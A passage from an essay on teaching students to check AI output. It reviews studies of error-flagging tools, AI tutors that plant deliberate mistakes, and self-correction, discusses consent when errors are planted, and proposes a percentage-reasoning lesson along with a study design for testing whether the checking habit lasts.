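The red marks are often wrong, however. In 13 human-labelled traces, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were errors. GPT-5 with a simple instruction found 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues chose to accept false alarms because a missed error sends the reader back to search the whole trace. An expert can dismiss about two false alarms for every real error, but a beginner may not be able to tell them apart and could learn to ignore the red marks or distrust sound mathematics.

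Sixteen users gave ReasonDiag an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors. The study had no comparison group, so these ratings don't show that users found more errors than they would have in plain text.

Both tools also need the full trace, which many tutoring products never receive. A summary could leave out the line where the model went wrong.

### Making the AI's error the assignment

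A teacher can also make checking the task. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) presents AlgoGPT, a programming tutor with two modes. In one, the student writes the code and the AI responds with questions and hints. In the other, the student gives instructions in plain language and the AI deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes or missing logic for the student to review. Programming suits this exercise because students can run the code and see it fail. A false claim about percentages doesn't produce an error message, so a teacher has to give the feedback.

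Such exercises need many believable wrong solutions, which capable models are bad at writing. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a student's flawed working without the final answer and told them to continue in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer 21.6% of the time and corrected the mistake 70.4% of the time. A much smaller Llama model that the researchers trained for this task reached the student's answer 70.2% of the time.

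Models can also produce a wrong answer without a believable mistake. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to explain how a student got 4 for a problem about plastic spoons, it solved the problem correctly, getting 10, and then subtracted 6 for no good reason. A student would learn nothing useful from finding that error. Ikram and colleagues therefore keep a solution only if its reasoning leads to the intended wrong answer and an AI judge rates it as something a seventh grader could plausibly have written. They also remove solutions that repeat the same misconception.

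In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two annotators examine 401 faulty programs without knowing whether a student or Claude Sonnet 4 had written them. The researchers report that the AI's errors were indistinguishable from students' own. On the problems students struggled with most, though, the models' errors were more varied but less like those of students.

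Neither paper tested the errors on learners. Both also aim to reproduce mistakes that students make, which suits a lesson about misconceptions better than a lesson about AI. A model may invent a source, accept a loaded question or skip a condition in a long problem, and practice with common student errors may not prepare students to notice those mistakes. Teachers could instead save real AI answers that turned out to be wrong. These take longer to collect, but teachers don't have to guess whether an AI would make such a mistake.

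Whatever the source, the exercises should include plenty of correct solutions. If every solution contains an error, students can do well by always objecting, and that habit would serve them badly with a tutor that is usually right.

### Correcting the student's own errors

Asking students to correct their own mistakes is a different exercise with stronger evidence behind it. In a preregistered experiment, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 US adults to write equations for problems about fences. None of them had solved a simple problem of this kind beforehand. After each of three practice problems, they received the correct answer, a general explanation, an explanation that also covered their particular error, or a conversation with an AI tutor that used questions to guide them to the answer.

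In one problem, 500 feet of fencing surrounds a rectangular yard except for a 10-foot gate. A participant wrote x + 2y = 500, leaving out a whole side. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, then asked whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

The tutor guided people to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On test questions similar to the practice problems, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read explanations, although the researchers had predicted no benefit. This result was barely significant (p = .048), and they had no advantage on the two questions that tested other skills. The practice took an average of 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other groups, but people found it less frustrating.

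Neither kind of explanation reliably beat the correct answer alone. This casts doubt on the idea that students, at least beginners, learn much from the reason an AI gives for a flag. It doesn't overturn the finding by Alemdag and colleagues that explanations make erroneous examples more useful, because that research pooled many experiments and concerned other people's errors. Both results fit the view that students need to do something with an explanation besides read it.

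The experiment provides little evidence about vigilance, because the tutor had the correct equation and the participants did well by following its questions. To correct an AI, by contrast, a student has to doubt a source that is usually better informed, find the mistake without guidance and keep to that judgement if the AI disagrees. Asher and colleagues' method could still help indirectly, because a student who has worked out why their own answer of 110 was wrong knows enough to object when an AI gives the same answer.

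### Being honest about planted errors

A planted error can cause the harm it is meant to teach students to avoid, as happened in the first statistics study by Li and colleagues. Beginners are especially at risk because they are the least able to spot the error themselves.

The chatbot workshops run by Ozturk and colleagues show how difficult consent can be. Children as young as 8 took part, and they couldn't turn off the hidden errors. Parents gave written consent, the children agreed to take part and a university ethics board approved the study. But children without consent for the research did the same activities as the others, so a parent's refusal may have kept a child's data out of the study without keeping the child away from the errors. The workshops did teach older students to look for AI errors, and the software included a button that had another model check an answer.

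Teachers can avoid most of the deception by announcing at the start of term that some AI work will contain mistakes, and that they will reveal each one before the lesson ends. Students still won't know which answers are wrong. The announcement also prompts them to check, so the exercise gives them practice but no longer tests whether they would check unprompted, which is a reasonable trade-off in a classroom.

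The correction has to reach every student, including anyone who leaves early. It should identify the false statement, explain why it is false and give the right answer. An answer key isn't enough, because many of the programming students saw a correct model answer and thought their own wrong answer was similar. A short new problem afterwards would show who still has the misconception.

Students can also draw the wrong lesson from the disclosure. Middle-school students in the workshops built 34 chatbots for hobbies or fun, and ten of these were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student called two bots "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do, although one was meant to be wrong. A student who hears that a teacher planted an error might similarly conclude that AI is wrong only when someone makes it wrong. It would help to follow the planted errors with a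 real one that a current model made without being told to.

### A sample lesson

The following lesson is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. It assumes that students can already calculate a percentage of a number and that the teacher has told them that any piece of AI work may be right or wrong.

Students first work out alone what a customer pays when a price of 100 rises by 20%, falls by 20% and then has 10% tax added, and they write down how sure they are. The teacher collects these answers before anyone sees the AI's work, and can see from them who believes that the rise and fall cancel out.

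Each student then reads four short pieces of AI reasoning. Each piece responds to a web page's claim about a price of 100 and ends with 10% tax:

| Claim on the web page | What the AI does | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A 20% rise and a 20% fall cancel | Accepts the claim and gets 110 | Reject: it should be 105.60 |
| A 25% rise and a 20% fall cancel | Accepts the claim and gets 110 | Accept |
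| A 10% rise and a 10% fall cancel | Flags the claim as false and gets 108.90 | Accept |
| A 100% rise and a 50% fall cancel | Flags the claim as false and gets 165 | Reject: it should be 110 |

The set is designed so that students have to test the claims to get all four right. A student who trusts everything gets two right, and so does a student who rejects everything. A student who has memorised "percentage changes never cancel" also gets only two, because a rise from 100 to 125 followed by a 20% fall does lead back to 100. The last row also shows students that an AI's flag can be wrong.

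For each piece, students underline the assumption that the rest depends on, decide whether to accept the AI's answer, and give a reason that includes a calculation. "It looks wrong" and "the AI explained it well" don't count as reasons. Underlining the assumption is meant to help students who wrote 110 at the start and would otherwise take the AI's 110 as confirmation.

The teacher then reveals which pieces were wrong. Students correct them and explain what the AI should have tested. Students who made the same mistake at the start also correct their own work, with the help of questions from the teacher or a tutor. Finally, everyone solves a new problem without AI, such as a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall, which turns 100 into 75 before tax.

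Over the next few weeks, the teacher removes the support. Students stop underlining the assumption, then the teacher stops reminding them to give a reason, and eventually AI work is an ordinary part of an assignment on another topic. Most of this later work should be correct, as a good tutor's would be. The main drawback is that one problem takes up most of a lesson, so the method makes sense for a few important misconceptions but not for every page of the textbook.

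### Testing whether the checking lasts

In that lesson, students would still be checking in response to a prompt. Researchers would have to observe them later, in a different setting, to find out whether they also check unprompted.

Researchers could randomly assign classes to the proposed lesson or to one that covers the same mathematics with only correct AI work. A month later, both groups would do ordinary homework in another subject with an AI tutor, and no one would mention errors. The tutor's work would be mostly correct but include a mistake that each student knew enough to catch, as Kubsch recommends. Some students would get a familiar kind of error, such as a false claim from a source, and others a kind they hadn't practised. The automation experiments suggest that results could differ greatly between the two kinds of error.

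Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it and relying on it, and point out that most studies measure only reliance. The homework software could record all three by logging whether a student asks the tutor if it is sure, opens the original source or tries a calculation, and then keeps or changes the answer. Researchers would need the same records for the tutor's correct answers to tell better judgement from general distrust.

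Such a study would need to be large. Suppose 15% of students would normally catch the planted error, and the lesson raises this to 25%. If students' results were independent, researchers would need about 250 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But students in the same class tend to behave alike. With 25 students per class and a modest correlation of 0.1 between classmates, each group would need about 850 students, or 34 classes.

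The hidden error raises the same ethical problem as before, but announcing it just before the homework would ruin this test. Parents and students could instead consent at the start of the year to occasional unannounced errors, with a correction as soon as everyone has handed in the work. That correction would alert the students, so researchers couldn't reliably test the same class again. To see whether the habit lasts longer than a month, they would have to set aside other classes at the start and test them for the first time at the end of the school year.
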